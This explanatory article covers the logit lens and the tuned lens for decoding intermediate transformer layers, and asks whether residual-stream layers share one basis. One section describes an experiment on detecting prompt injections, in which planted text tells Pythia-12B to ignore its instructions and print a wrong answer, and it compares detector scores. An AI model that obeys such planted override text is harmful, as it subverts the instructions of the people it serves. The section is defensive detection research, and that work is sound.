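# The tuned lens and the comparison of residual-stream layers across depth

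## What are the residual stream, neuron weights and the logit lens?

The tuned lens turns the internal state at any layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, into a prediction of the next word. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* as a fix for an older method, the logit lens, which applies the network's own output step to earlier layers. The tuned lens adds a small learned map for each layer. Belrose and colleagues explained the need for these maps partly by representational drift, a change with depth in how the network encodes the same information. If drift is large, anyone who compares or multiplies weights from distant layers may be wrongly assuming that those layers encode information the same way. Both lenses, and the worry about drift, depend on a running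 total that the transformer keeps at each position in the text and that every layer adds to.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network first replaces each input token with its vector from an embedding matrix, then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. In the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, these vectors have 1,600 coordinates. They pass through 48 layers, each of which outputs vectors of the same size. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

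Those scores are the logits. Each is a dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) between the normalized final vector and the unembedding's vector for that token, so it tends to be large when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

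Perplexity measures how well such predictions match real text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

To compare two sets of predictions with each other, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the usual definition:

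D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when Q gives very little probability to outcomes that are common under P. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, D(P‖Q) is 0.74 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.53 bits. This asymmetry caused some problems in the first interpretation of the logit lens results.

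### The residual stream

Write h_l for the vector at one position as it enters layer l, counting layers from zero, so that h_0 is the embedding. Each layer computes an update F_l and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Researchers call this vector the residual stream. No layer replaces it. With L layers, the vector that reaches the output is the embedding plus every update along the way:

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

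An update has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text (the shorthand F_l(h_l) hides this dependence), and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position alone. Each part first normalizes its own copy of the stream. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The stream itself keeps its original values. One last normalization stands before the unembedding W_U:

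logits = W_U Norm(h_L)

This is a pre-LayerNorm transformer. The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition, so the final vector was no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this order post-LN.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it with a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it, so layer 30 can directly read what layer 3 wrote.

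An affine map multiplies a vector x by a matrix A and then adds a fixed vector b, giving Ax + b. A change of basis describes the same vectors along a new set of axes, such as northeast and northwest instead of north and east. An invertible matrix converts one description into the other, so no information is lost. Setting normalization aside, Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated the stream and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. On this view, coordinate 700 of GPT-2's stream has no meaning by itself. The model's behavior depends on how the vectors that some layers write line up with the vectors that other layers read with.

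GPT-2's successors have kept most of this design. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe next-token training, the decoder-only transformer and normalization before each block as "remarkably consistent across most major models". The normalization has become simpler. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models since 2023, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector without subtracting the mean.

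A few recent designs alter the sum, so the simple equation for h_(l+1) does not hold for them as written. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models whose stream is several times wider than usual and is mixed by a learned matrix at each step instead of being passed on unchanged. In Attention Residuals, a Kimi team design summarized in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer takes a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that vary by layer and input.

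### What a neuron reads and writes

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, define the MLP, under the name feed-forward network, as two affine maps with a nonlinear function σ between them. For a normalized stream vector x:

MLP(x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

The same formula splits into neurons. Neuron i owns one row of W_1, its input weights, and one column of W_2, its output weights. It takes the dot product of its input weights with x, adds a bias, and passes the result through σ to get a single number, its activation. It then adds its output weights to the stream, multiplied by that activation:

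activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which is similar but smoother. In a stream with only three coordinates, a ReLU neuron might have input weights (1, 0, −1), output weights (0, 2, 0) and no bias. For x = (3, 5, 1), the dot product is 2, so the neuron adds (0, 4, 0) to the stream. For x = (1, 5, 3), the dot product is −2, so the neuron adds nothing. The input weights determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it then adds to the stream.

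Many current models use a slightly different neuron. In the SwiGLU design that Sun and colleagues describe for the Llama family, each neuron has two input vectors, a "gate" and an "up" vector, but still one output vector. The model takes the dot product of x with each input vector, passes the gate's result through a nonlinearity, and multiplies it by the up vector's result to get the activation.

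In every variant, a neuron's input and output weights have as many coordinates as the stream. A researcher can therefore compute the dot product of one neuron's output weights with the input weights of a neuron twenty layers later, or with a token's vector in the unembedding. These products take little compute, since they need no text and no run of the model, and there are a great many of them. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. The largest GPT-2 therefore has 6,400 neurons per layer and about 307,000 in total, all writing into the same 1,600 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret directly because so many neurons write into it.

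### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist made a direct attempt anyway in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Most earlier work on the insides of transformers had looked at attention, that is, at which positions send information to which. The post looked at the stream instead and asked what the vector at a middle layer would amount to as a prediction. The procedure is to take the final step of the model and apply it at layer l:

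LogitLens(h_l) = W_U Norm(h_l)

The formula is easiest to understand next to the full computation. Starting from h_l, the model's actual logits are

W_U Norm( h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)) )

and the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues put it, sets all the remaining updates to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if the layers still to come added nothing. At the very top there are no layers left and the lens reproduces the model's output exactly; further down it leaves out more and more. It also needs no training. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, contrast it on this point with a probe, a separate classifier that a researcher must train on labeled examples for each layer and each property of interest. A comment under nostalgebraist's post credits a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, with essentially the same technique a few months before.

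To test the lens on GPT-2, nostalgebraist used the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3, which describes GPT-3 as an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-2's vocabulary splits "autoregressive" after "aut". At that position, the top token in some of the earlier layers is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a real word from neuroscience. Later layers give the correct continuation, "oregressive". At "175", the lens first shows "million", then in later layers a comma, which is also the model's final answer. The abstract actually continues with "billion", so this example shows that the lens tracks the model's eventual output even when that output is wrong.

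Across the passage, the readings roughly progressed with depth. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and still later layers gave better guesses, though some positions skipped a phase. Because the top token accounts for only one of 50,257 probabilities, nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final top token at every layer. By the middle layers, that token was usually already near the top. The KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's distribution also fell fairly smoothly with depth. Belrose and colleagues later summarized the GPT-2 result as distributions that converge "roughly monotonically" to the final answer.

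The lens's predictions could also converge late. In one test, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted a second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers, even though the earlier phrase was available to copy from the start. In a text that repeated itself many times, the lens showed the pattern only in the upper half of the network.

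GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an untouched embedding decodes to roughly the input token. That is seldom the right next token, so the decoded token usually has to change somewhere in the stack. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late layers the output. Instead, the input token was almost never the top prediction after the first layer, and by KL divergence the stream at that point was already closer to the final output than to the input. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model discards its input almost at once. But in the plasma example GPT-2 did copy the word from its input, so the word must have survived in some form.

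Readers of the post objected that KL divergence is not a distance, and that measuring divergence only from the output could mislead. Nostalgebraist then measured from the input as well, which weakened the claim. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is low for a prediction but high for an arbitrary word in a vocabulary of 50,000. The first "plasma" in the text kept its rank strikingly well. Context also mattered, and results differed greatly among three commas in the same passage. The input token still soon disappears from the top of the list, but the lens cannot show how much information about it stays in the stream.

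That limit is general. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token. Barez and colleagues add that the lens is correlational, because it projects a vector onto the vocabulary without testing whether the resulting tokens play any part in the computation. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" with a similar caveat in mind, that the stream presumably holds other information that token logits do not show.

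Even so, it is strange that the logit lens gives sensible readings at a layer as early as the twelfth. GPT-2 uses the shared matrix only to embed input tokens and to compute predictions after the last layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which gives some reason to expect continuity across layers, yet the same lens gives poor results on several other models.

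## How does the tuned lens decode an intermediate layer?

The logit lens gave readable results on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and got little useful information. A modified lens that kept the model's last layer and skipped only the layers before it helped in part. Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual open model from 2022, and OPT-125M, the smallest model in a family from Meta. In more than half of the layers of each model, the lens's top token was often the input token. After "the best of times", for example, the lens would predict "times" again, which is almost never the next word.

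The echo probably reflects information in the stream, which begins as the embedding of the input token, but it is of little use to someone who wants a prediction. It also makes layers and models hard to compare, because the lens may show the current token at one layer and a prediction of the next token at another.

### Bias in the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues found that even when the logit lens's readings look sensible, it systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. To measure this, let p(v) be the probability that the model's final output gives to token v, averaged over every position in a dataset, and let q_l(v) be the same average for the lens at layer l. The lens's bias at layer l is the KL divergence D(p‖q_l), measured in bits, which is zero only if the two averages agree for every token. Because the averaging comes first, errors that cancel out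 across the dataset do not add to the bias. Suppose the model gives "the" an average probability of 4%, and the lens at some layer gives it 0.1%. That token adds 0.04 × log₂(0.04 / 0.001), or about 0.21 bits, to the bias.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens is about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means the lens understates average token probabilities by a factor of 16, using a geometric mean that weights each token by the probability the model gives it. At 5 bits the factor is 32. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues applied the same measure to the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models from an EleutherAI family built for research. They differ by only 0.0068 bits, although Pythia-12B is about 75 times larger.

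This bias undermines the interpretation of the lens's readings as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of readings, from the first layer to the last, the prediction trajectory. A rational believer cannot expect to revise a belief in a known direction, because someone who already knows that tomorrow's evidence will raise their estimate should raise it today. With a biased lens, anyone can predict before seeing the text that "the" will gain probability by the last layer. Belrose and colleagues describe this as a betting opportunity, since a gambler who always bet on the tokens whose probabilities the lens sets too low would make money on average, without limit.

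### Replacing the remaining layers

The tuned lens comes from considering the remaining updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. If R_l is their sum from layer l onward, the model's actual logits are W_U Norm( h_l + R_l ). Computing R_l exactly means running the rest of the model, so a lens has to replace it with something that takes less compute.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the final normalization and the unembedding have only ever worked on streams that contain it. Without that vector, they receive an input unlike any they met in training, and their output may be nonsense. Belrose and colleagues therefore first replace R_l with a learned constant b_l, one vector for each layer:

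debiased lens = W_U Norm( h_l + b_l )

The constant b_l can correct for a fixed shift added by the remaining layers. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the first being the logit of "yes" and the second the logit of "no", and ignore normalization. If the remaining layers always add (0, 3), a state of (2, 0) becomes (2, 3), and the model answers "no". The logit lens decodes (2, 0) directly and gives "yes". Setting b_l to (0, 3) corrects this for every input.

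A constant cannot help when the remaining updates depend on the state. Suppose instead that the later layers swap the two coordinates, so that (2, 0) becomes (0, 2) and (0, 2) becomes (2, 0). The updates are (−2, 2) and (2, −2). If both states are equally common, the updates average to zero, so the best constant is no better than the logit lens, which gets both states wrong. A matrix that swaps the coordinates decodes both correctly.

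Belrose and colleagues had reasons to expect a need for such a matrix in real models. A few coordinates of the stream have very high variance, and these differ between layers. The way coordinates vary together also drifts with depth. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the method's software, explains the point more simply: representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from one layer to the next. The last step is therefore to multiply the state by a learned matrix A_l, with as many rows and columns as the stream has coordinates:

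TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U Norm( A_l h_l + b_l )

This is the logit lens applied to a translated state, and the pair (A_l, b_l) is the translator for layer l. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the translated state equals h_l + (A_l − I)h_l + b_l. The tuned lens therefore estimates the missing updates as

R_l ≈ (A_l − I)h_l + b_l

The documentation also describes the method as replacing the last layers of the model with an affine map. The formula is the same whether the translator re-expresses information already in the stream or approximates computation the later layers have yet to do.

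### Training a translator

Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train only the translators. The loss is the KL divergence D(p‖q_l), averaged over many positions in ordinary text, where p is the model's final distribution at a position and q_l is the tuned lens's distribution at layer l.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the token that actually came next. In the GPT-3 abstract, "175" is followed by "billion", but GPT-2 predicts a comma. Training on the real text would reward the lens for showing "billion" at every layer, even though GPT-2 doesn't predict it. A probe trained on correct labels can learn facts about the task that the model has not learned. Belrose and colleagues removed the incentive to do this by training on the model's output. That output also provides more training signal, since it gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary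 at each position.

Every translator starts as the identity, with A_l = I and b_l = 0, so at the first training step the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. The usual implementation stores the translator as h + Wh + b and starts W at zero. Weight decay continually shrinks the learned parameters, which pulls the translator back toward the logit lens unless moving away from it lowers the loss enough to outweigh the decay. Training takes 250 steps, each on a batch of 2^18 (262,144) tokens, or about 65.5 million tokens in total, which is very little text by the standards of language models. Belrose and colleagues could train the translators for all layers of a model in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

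Where they could, they trained on text that the model's developers had held out for validation. The Tuned Lens software tutorial, *Training and evaluating lenses*, does the same for Pythia-160M. It trains the lens on the validation portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and evaluates it on 16.4 million tokens from the test portion.

A more obvious design would give each layer its own unembedding. The cost of that depends on the size of the vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 coordinates and 50,257 tokens, the sizes are:

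| | One layer | All 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Translator (matrix and bias) | 2.56 million | 123 million |
| New unembedding | 80.4 million | 3.86 billion |

Learning a new unembedding for every layer would take more than twice as many parameters as GPT-2 has. The tuned lens instead reuses the model's own unembedding and learns a translator for each layer that changes only the input vector. Each translator is about 31 times smaller than an unembedding. This reduces the number of parameters to learn and store, but decoding a layer still requires one multiplication by the full unembedding.

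The smaller design is also more restrictive. Ignoring normalization, a translator followed by the unembedding amounts to the matrix W_U A_l, so all tokens must share one adjustment to the stream. A newly trained unembedding could change each token's vector independently, which would give it far more capacity to learn things that the model's own output step cannot express.

### Perplexity and bias after training

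The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the network on the Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model Belrose and colleagues tested. Its results also varied less between independently trained models. Perplexity is a useful check because it depends on the real next token, which the lens was not trained to predict. The tuned lens also gave usable predictions on GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

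*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compares the two lenses on the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. At layer 0, the top token was correct 3.0% of the time with the logit lens and 9.0% with the tuned lens. At layer 8, it was correct 22.7% and 29.7% of the time, and at the last layer the two lenses agreed. With both lenses, accuracy rose by one or two percentage points per layer early on and by five or six points per layer from layers 7 to 9. Training the lens therefore improved the readings on GPT-2 but did not much change the pattern across layers. The difference between the lenses matters more for models on which the logit lens hardly works.

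In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens is also much less biased than the logit lens, which stays heavily biased until the very end of the network. The training loss more or less guarantees this, because a lens's bias cannot exceed its average loss on the same data. This bound follows from the joint convexity of KL divergence, which means that the divergence between two averaged distributions is never larger than the average divergence between the individual ones.

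Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, checked the result by sorting the vocabulary of Pythia-6.9B by frequency and comparing each token's average probability at four intermediate layers with its average at the output. The tuned lens's averages closely matched the output's. The logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers, but its averages moved closer to the output's in later layers.

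Low bias removes the objection about predictable revisions, but it is a weak test of whether the lens's output is informative. A lens that ignored its input and always returned the overall frequency of each token in the model's output would have no bias but very high perplexity. A useful lens needs both low bias and low perplexity, and even then its output may not reflect the features the model uses. Belrose and colleagues examined this with separate causal experiments.

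### Using a lens on other models and other data

Each translator is trained for one layer of one model, although Belrose and colleagues found that it usually works on neighboring layers with a modest loss in performance. They also tested whether a lens still works after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into, for example, a chat assistant. They combined translators trained on LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared this transferred lens with one trained directly on Vicuna.

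On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The two did not differ significantly on a set of assistant conversations. The transferred lens also did much better than the logit lens. A single set of translators may therefore be enough for studying many fine-tuned versions of one base model. The result also suggests that this fine-tuning changed the relevant parts of the stream little, though it comes from one pair of models.

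A change of language can make the lens less reliable. *Indic-TunedLens* (Panchal, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) trained translators for Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages, on text in English and ten Indian languages. It compared the resulting lens with one built for English-centered models on a single Hindi exam question. The English-centered lens produced readings that leaned toward English tokens, and their uncertainty varied irregularly across layers. With the new lens, uncertainty fell more smoothly with depth, and more of the readings were meaningful Hindi. The broader tests used the logit lens as the baseline, and there the trained lens was more accurate, mostly in the early layers. For most of the Indian languages, the logit lens scored below 2% in roughly the first half of the network, while the trained lens scored between 3% and 6% through the middle layers.

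The tuned lens's gains over the logit lens nearly vanish on images. Some language models accept pictures as extra vectors placed among the text tokens, and *LatentLens* (2026) tests the tuned lens at those positions. The training followed the original recipe closely, with one translator per layer. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one combination of language model and image encoder and did worse on the other three. One likely reason is that the tuned lens learns to imitate the model's output, which may be a poor target at image positions because a model trained to produce only text gets little training in predicting what follows an image patch. The lens was also trained on only about 1.15 million image tokens, compared with 65.5 million text tokens in the original recipe.

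### Detecting prompt injections

One use Belrose and colleagues proposed for prediction trajectories was detecting prompt injection attacks, in which someone plants text in a model's input that tells it to disregard its instructions and do something else. If the attack changes how the answer forms, the trajectory should look unusual.

To test this, Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia-12B on nine question-answering and classification tasks. In the attacked version, the prompt also contained a message telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log probability that the lens gave to each possible answer at each layer, then combined these values into one vector per prompt. They trained two standard outlier detectors on vectors from normal prompts only. Their baseline, which uses no lens, measures how far the state at the middle layer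 lies from the states that normal prompts produce.

The AUROC scores below give the probability that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. For each lens, the table shows the score of the better of the two outlier detectors.

| Task | Model's score, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
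|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
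| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five tasks, but so was the baseline. The tuned lens clearly outperformed the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did almost as well, and it did worse on MC TACO and SciQ. The experiment is convincing evidence that trajectories carry information about an attack, but it is a much weaker case for using the tuned lens as a detector, since a simpler method with no translators to train performed about as well overall. Every attack also used the same template, and the detector needs a short list of possible answers to track, which an assistant that writes free text does not have.

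Researchers have since moved to other internal signals. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The tuned lens was not among them. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model, and separated successful attacks, which the model obeyed, from failed ones. On Qwen, a classifier that reads the residual stream at a single layer scored 0.90 on failed attacks and 0.64 on successful ones. A detector that measures whether attention has moved away from the user's instruction scored 0.69 on failed attacks and 0.95 on successful ones. The same pattern appeared on Gemma.

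Detecting that an injection is present is therefore a different task from detecting that it has worked, and the 2023 experiment did not separate the two. Because the trajectories follow the candidate answers, they should mainly reveal attacks that changed the answer. The table partly supports this. Detection was perfect on the three tasks where accuracy fell to zero, and poor on SciQ, where the model still answered most questions correctly. MC TACO is an exception because the attack ruined the model's score there, yet the lens reached only 0.74.

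### At what depth does a prediction form?

A trajectory also gives an input's prediction depth, which Belrose and colleagues define as the number of layers after which the top prediction no longer changes. Easy inputs should have a low prediction depth. On the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, the predictions decoded from Pythia-12B's early layers become very confident once the model has processed "It was the best of times", which suggests that it has partly memorized the passage.

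"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" checks whether prediction depth tracks difficulty by comparing it with a measure from the model's training. EleutherAI published 143 evenly spaced snapshots of Pythia-12B, which show when in training the model's answer to a given question stopped changing. If prediction depth tracks difficulty, questions that the model settled late in training should also need more layers. With the tuned lens, the two measures had a positive rank correlation on all 11 tasks in the comparison, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA. Prediction depths from the logit lens correlated less well on eight of the tasks, including QQP (−0.34, compared with 0.59 for the tuned lens), and better on MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande.

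Intermediate predictions can also be more accurate than final ones. Danny Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to study prompts whose worked examples contain wrong answers, and found that predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by those examples than the final output was. The logit lens is too inaccurate on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for their method to work there. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens instead and found the same pattern in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, with accuracy peaking partway through the network and then falling to the level of random guessing at the output.

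Gupta and colleagues studied how predictions change with depth, using the translators that Belrose and colleagues had released for GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with about a third at the output. Around 80% of those early predictions differed from the model's final answer. Articles and prepositions reached the top rank at much earlier layers than nouns and verbs. When a factual answer took three tokens, the first appeared at about layer 27 of 32 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. This is presumably because the earlier tokens in an answer make the later ones easier to predict, as "New" does for "York".

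Gupta and colleagues describe the early readings as statistical guesses by the model. Because common tokens dominate the lens's training loss, they tested whether the lens itself was producing the pattern. They trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted for a thousandth of its normal weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This makes a simple training artifact unlikely, but the guesses could still come from the lens rather than the model. When a state contains little information about the next word, the best the lens can do is predict from overall word frequencies, which the learned constant b_l can supply on its own. The finding is good evidence that early states contain little information about the next token, but weaker evidence that the model represents "the" as a candidate there.

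Researchers have also used the tuned lens on models that do not process language. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, trained tuned lenses on protein models, whose tokens are amino acids. In many of these models, the top prediction was fixed well before the last layer, and the later layers mostly adjusted the probabilities around it. Because the vocabulary has only about 20 tokens, a new unembedding for each layer would be far smaller than a translator, so size is no longer a reason to keep the model's own unembedding.

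The training recipe has hardly changed in three years. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) again trained translators that start as the identity for 250 steps of 2^18 tokens. They studied language models with up to 3 billion parameters, including some that gain layers during training by copying existing ones and others that run the same block of layers several times. At each depth, they decoded the residual stream with both lenses and had the model answer questions from 19 tasks using only the layers up to that point.

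Kapl and colleagues interpret the results cautiously, arguing that a lens measures how accessible a prediction is to a particular readout and does not identify the layers that compute it. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model is likely to predict from what it is computing. A good reading at layer 10 shows that an affine map can take that layer's state to something close to the final answer. Whether layer 10 encodes that answer differently from the last layer is a separate question, which depends on what "encoding differently" means when both layers write to the same stream.

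## How can layers be incomparable if they share one vector space?

Needing a separate translator for each layer suggests that layers may represent information differently. Belrose and colleagues describe translators as maps "from the basis used at one layer of the network" to the basis that the final layer expects. William_S, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team from 2021 to 2024, drew a stronger conclusion from a discussion with Logan Riggs, who had worked on the tuned lens. On this view, the residual stream seems to go through linear transformations between layers, so its states at different layers are not directly comparable.

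That would interfere with two ways of studying neurons through their weights. The embedding-space view projects a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary. The other method computes virtual weights by multiplying an earlier neuron's output weights by a later neuron's input weights. William_S also suggested that the translators might correct both methods.

Layers from two separately trained networks are hard to compare directly because nothing in training makes the networks agree on coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compare the tuned lens to model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. An affine map between the halves is enough to make independently trained networks work together with little loss. The layers of a single transformer, however, all add to the same vector.

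In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, Chris Krapu asked the opposite question: why should layers be comparable? The logit lens seems to assume that if coordinate 12 is associated with "dog" at layer 2, it has the same association at layers 3 and 4. Krapu saw no reason for this in the model's training or structure. Nostalgebraist replied, "Because the model has residual connections."

### Rotating the whole model

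A residual connection, or skip connection, carries the old vector past a layer so that the layer's output can be added to it. The shared rotation that Elhage and colleagues described, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged, is a useful starting point for seeing what this connection implies about coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) gives a short derivation.

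Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or a reflection. Its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Replace every stream vector x with Qx, and change the two matrices of each MLP to match:

new W_1 = W_1 Qᵀ

new W_2 = Q W_2

Leaving out biases and normalization, the new MLP computes

Q W_2 σ(W_1 Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_2 σ(W_1 x)

The Qᵀ cancels the Q before the nonlinearity, so every neuron's activation is unchanged. The MLP's output F(x) becomes QF(x), and adding it to the rotated stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old result in the new coordinates. Attention works the same way. If the embedding starts in the rotated coordinates and the unembedding undoes the rotation, the model makes the same predictions on every input.

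The products of weights don't change either. Q rotates both the output weights of an early neuron and the input weights of a late one, which leaves their dot product the same. A virtual weight therefore doesn't depend on which shared coordinates a researcher uses.

Normalization limits which changes of basis are allowed. RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its length, and rotations preserve length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that orthogonal matrices commute with normalization, but invertible matrices in general do not, because they can change lengths, for example by stretching one axis.

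LayerNorm's mean subtraction adds a complication, because it removes the part of the vector that is equal in all coordinates, and rotating the vector can change that part. For example, subtracting the mean turns (3, 3) into (0, 0). But rotating (3, 3) by 45 degrees first gives about (0, 4.24), and subtracting the mean from that leaves (−2.12, 2.12).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by moving the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the learned scales into the matrices that read from it. This produces an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm, and any rotation of its stream leaves the output unchanged if the matrices are rotated to match. The symmetry therefore applies to GPT-2 too, once it is rewritten this way.

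The symmetry applies to what a finished model computes, but training can still treat coordinates differently. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from Anthropic, reports that individual coordinates in trained models have special significance. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate, and rules out LayerNorm as the cause. A rotation would make these coordinates look ordinary without changing the model's outputs.

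### Rotating each layer separately

All of this depends on using the same rotation at every layer. Suppose instead that the layers after some point use coordinates turned by 90 degrees, while the earlier layers keep the original ones. This rotation, R, sends (a, b) to (−b, a).

Suppose the stream is (1, 0) at that point and the next update is (0, 1). The original model passes on their sum, (1, 1), so the later layers now need R(1, 1), which is (−1, 1). Changing the layer's output weights can rotate the update to (−1, 0), but the skip connection still copies (1, 0) unchanged. The later layers therefore receive the sum (0, 0) instead of (−1, 1).

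The only general fix is to put a matrix on the skip connection too. If layer l uses the rotation Q_l and the next layer uses Q_(l+1), the old vector must be multiplied by Q_(l+1)Q_lᵀ before the layer's output is added. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix. As Thrash and colleagues write, the residual connection "requires a common orthogonal basis throughout the network".

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this problem while compressing models. Their method rotates the stream so that the directions in which it varies least line up with particular coordinates, then deletes those coordinates. They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but found that the signals at different blocks "were not aligned", so they computed a separate rotation for each block and added the extra matrices to the skip connections. The method removed 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping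 99% of its performance on a set of common-sense tasks.

"Aligned" here refers to the directions in which the stream varies most. These can differ between blocks even though a vector written by one block reaches the next with the same coordinates, so misalignment in this sense does not support the view that layers are incomparable. The need for an extra matrix on the skip connection confirms that the original model keeps one set of coordinates.

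Some recent models do have a learned matrix on this path. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the state X_l is a stack of several parallel streams, and each layer updates it as

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

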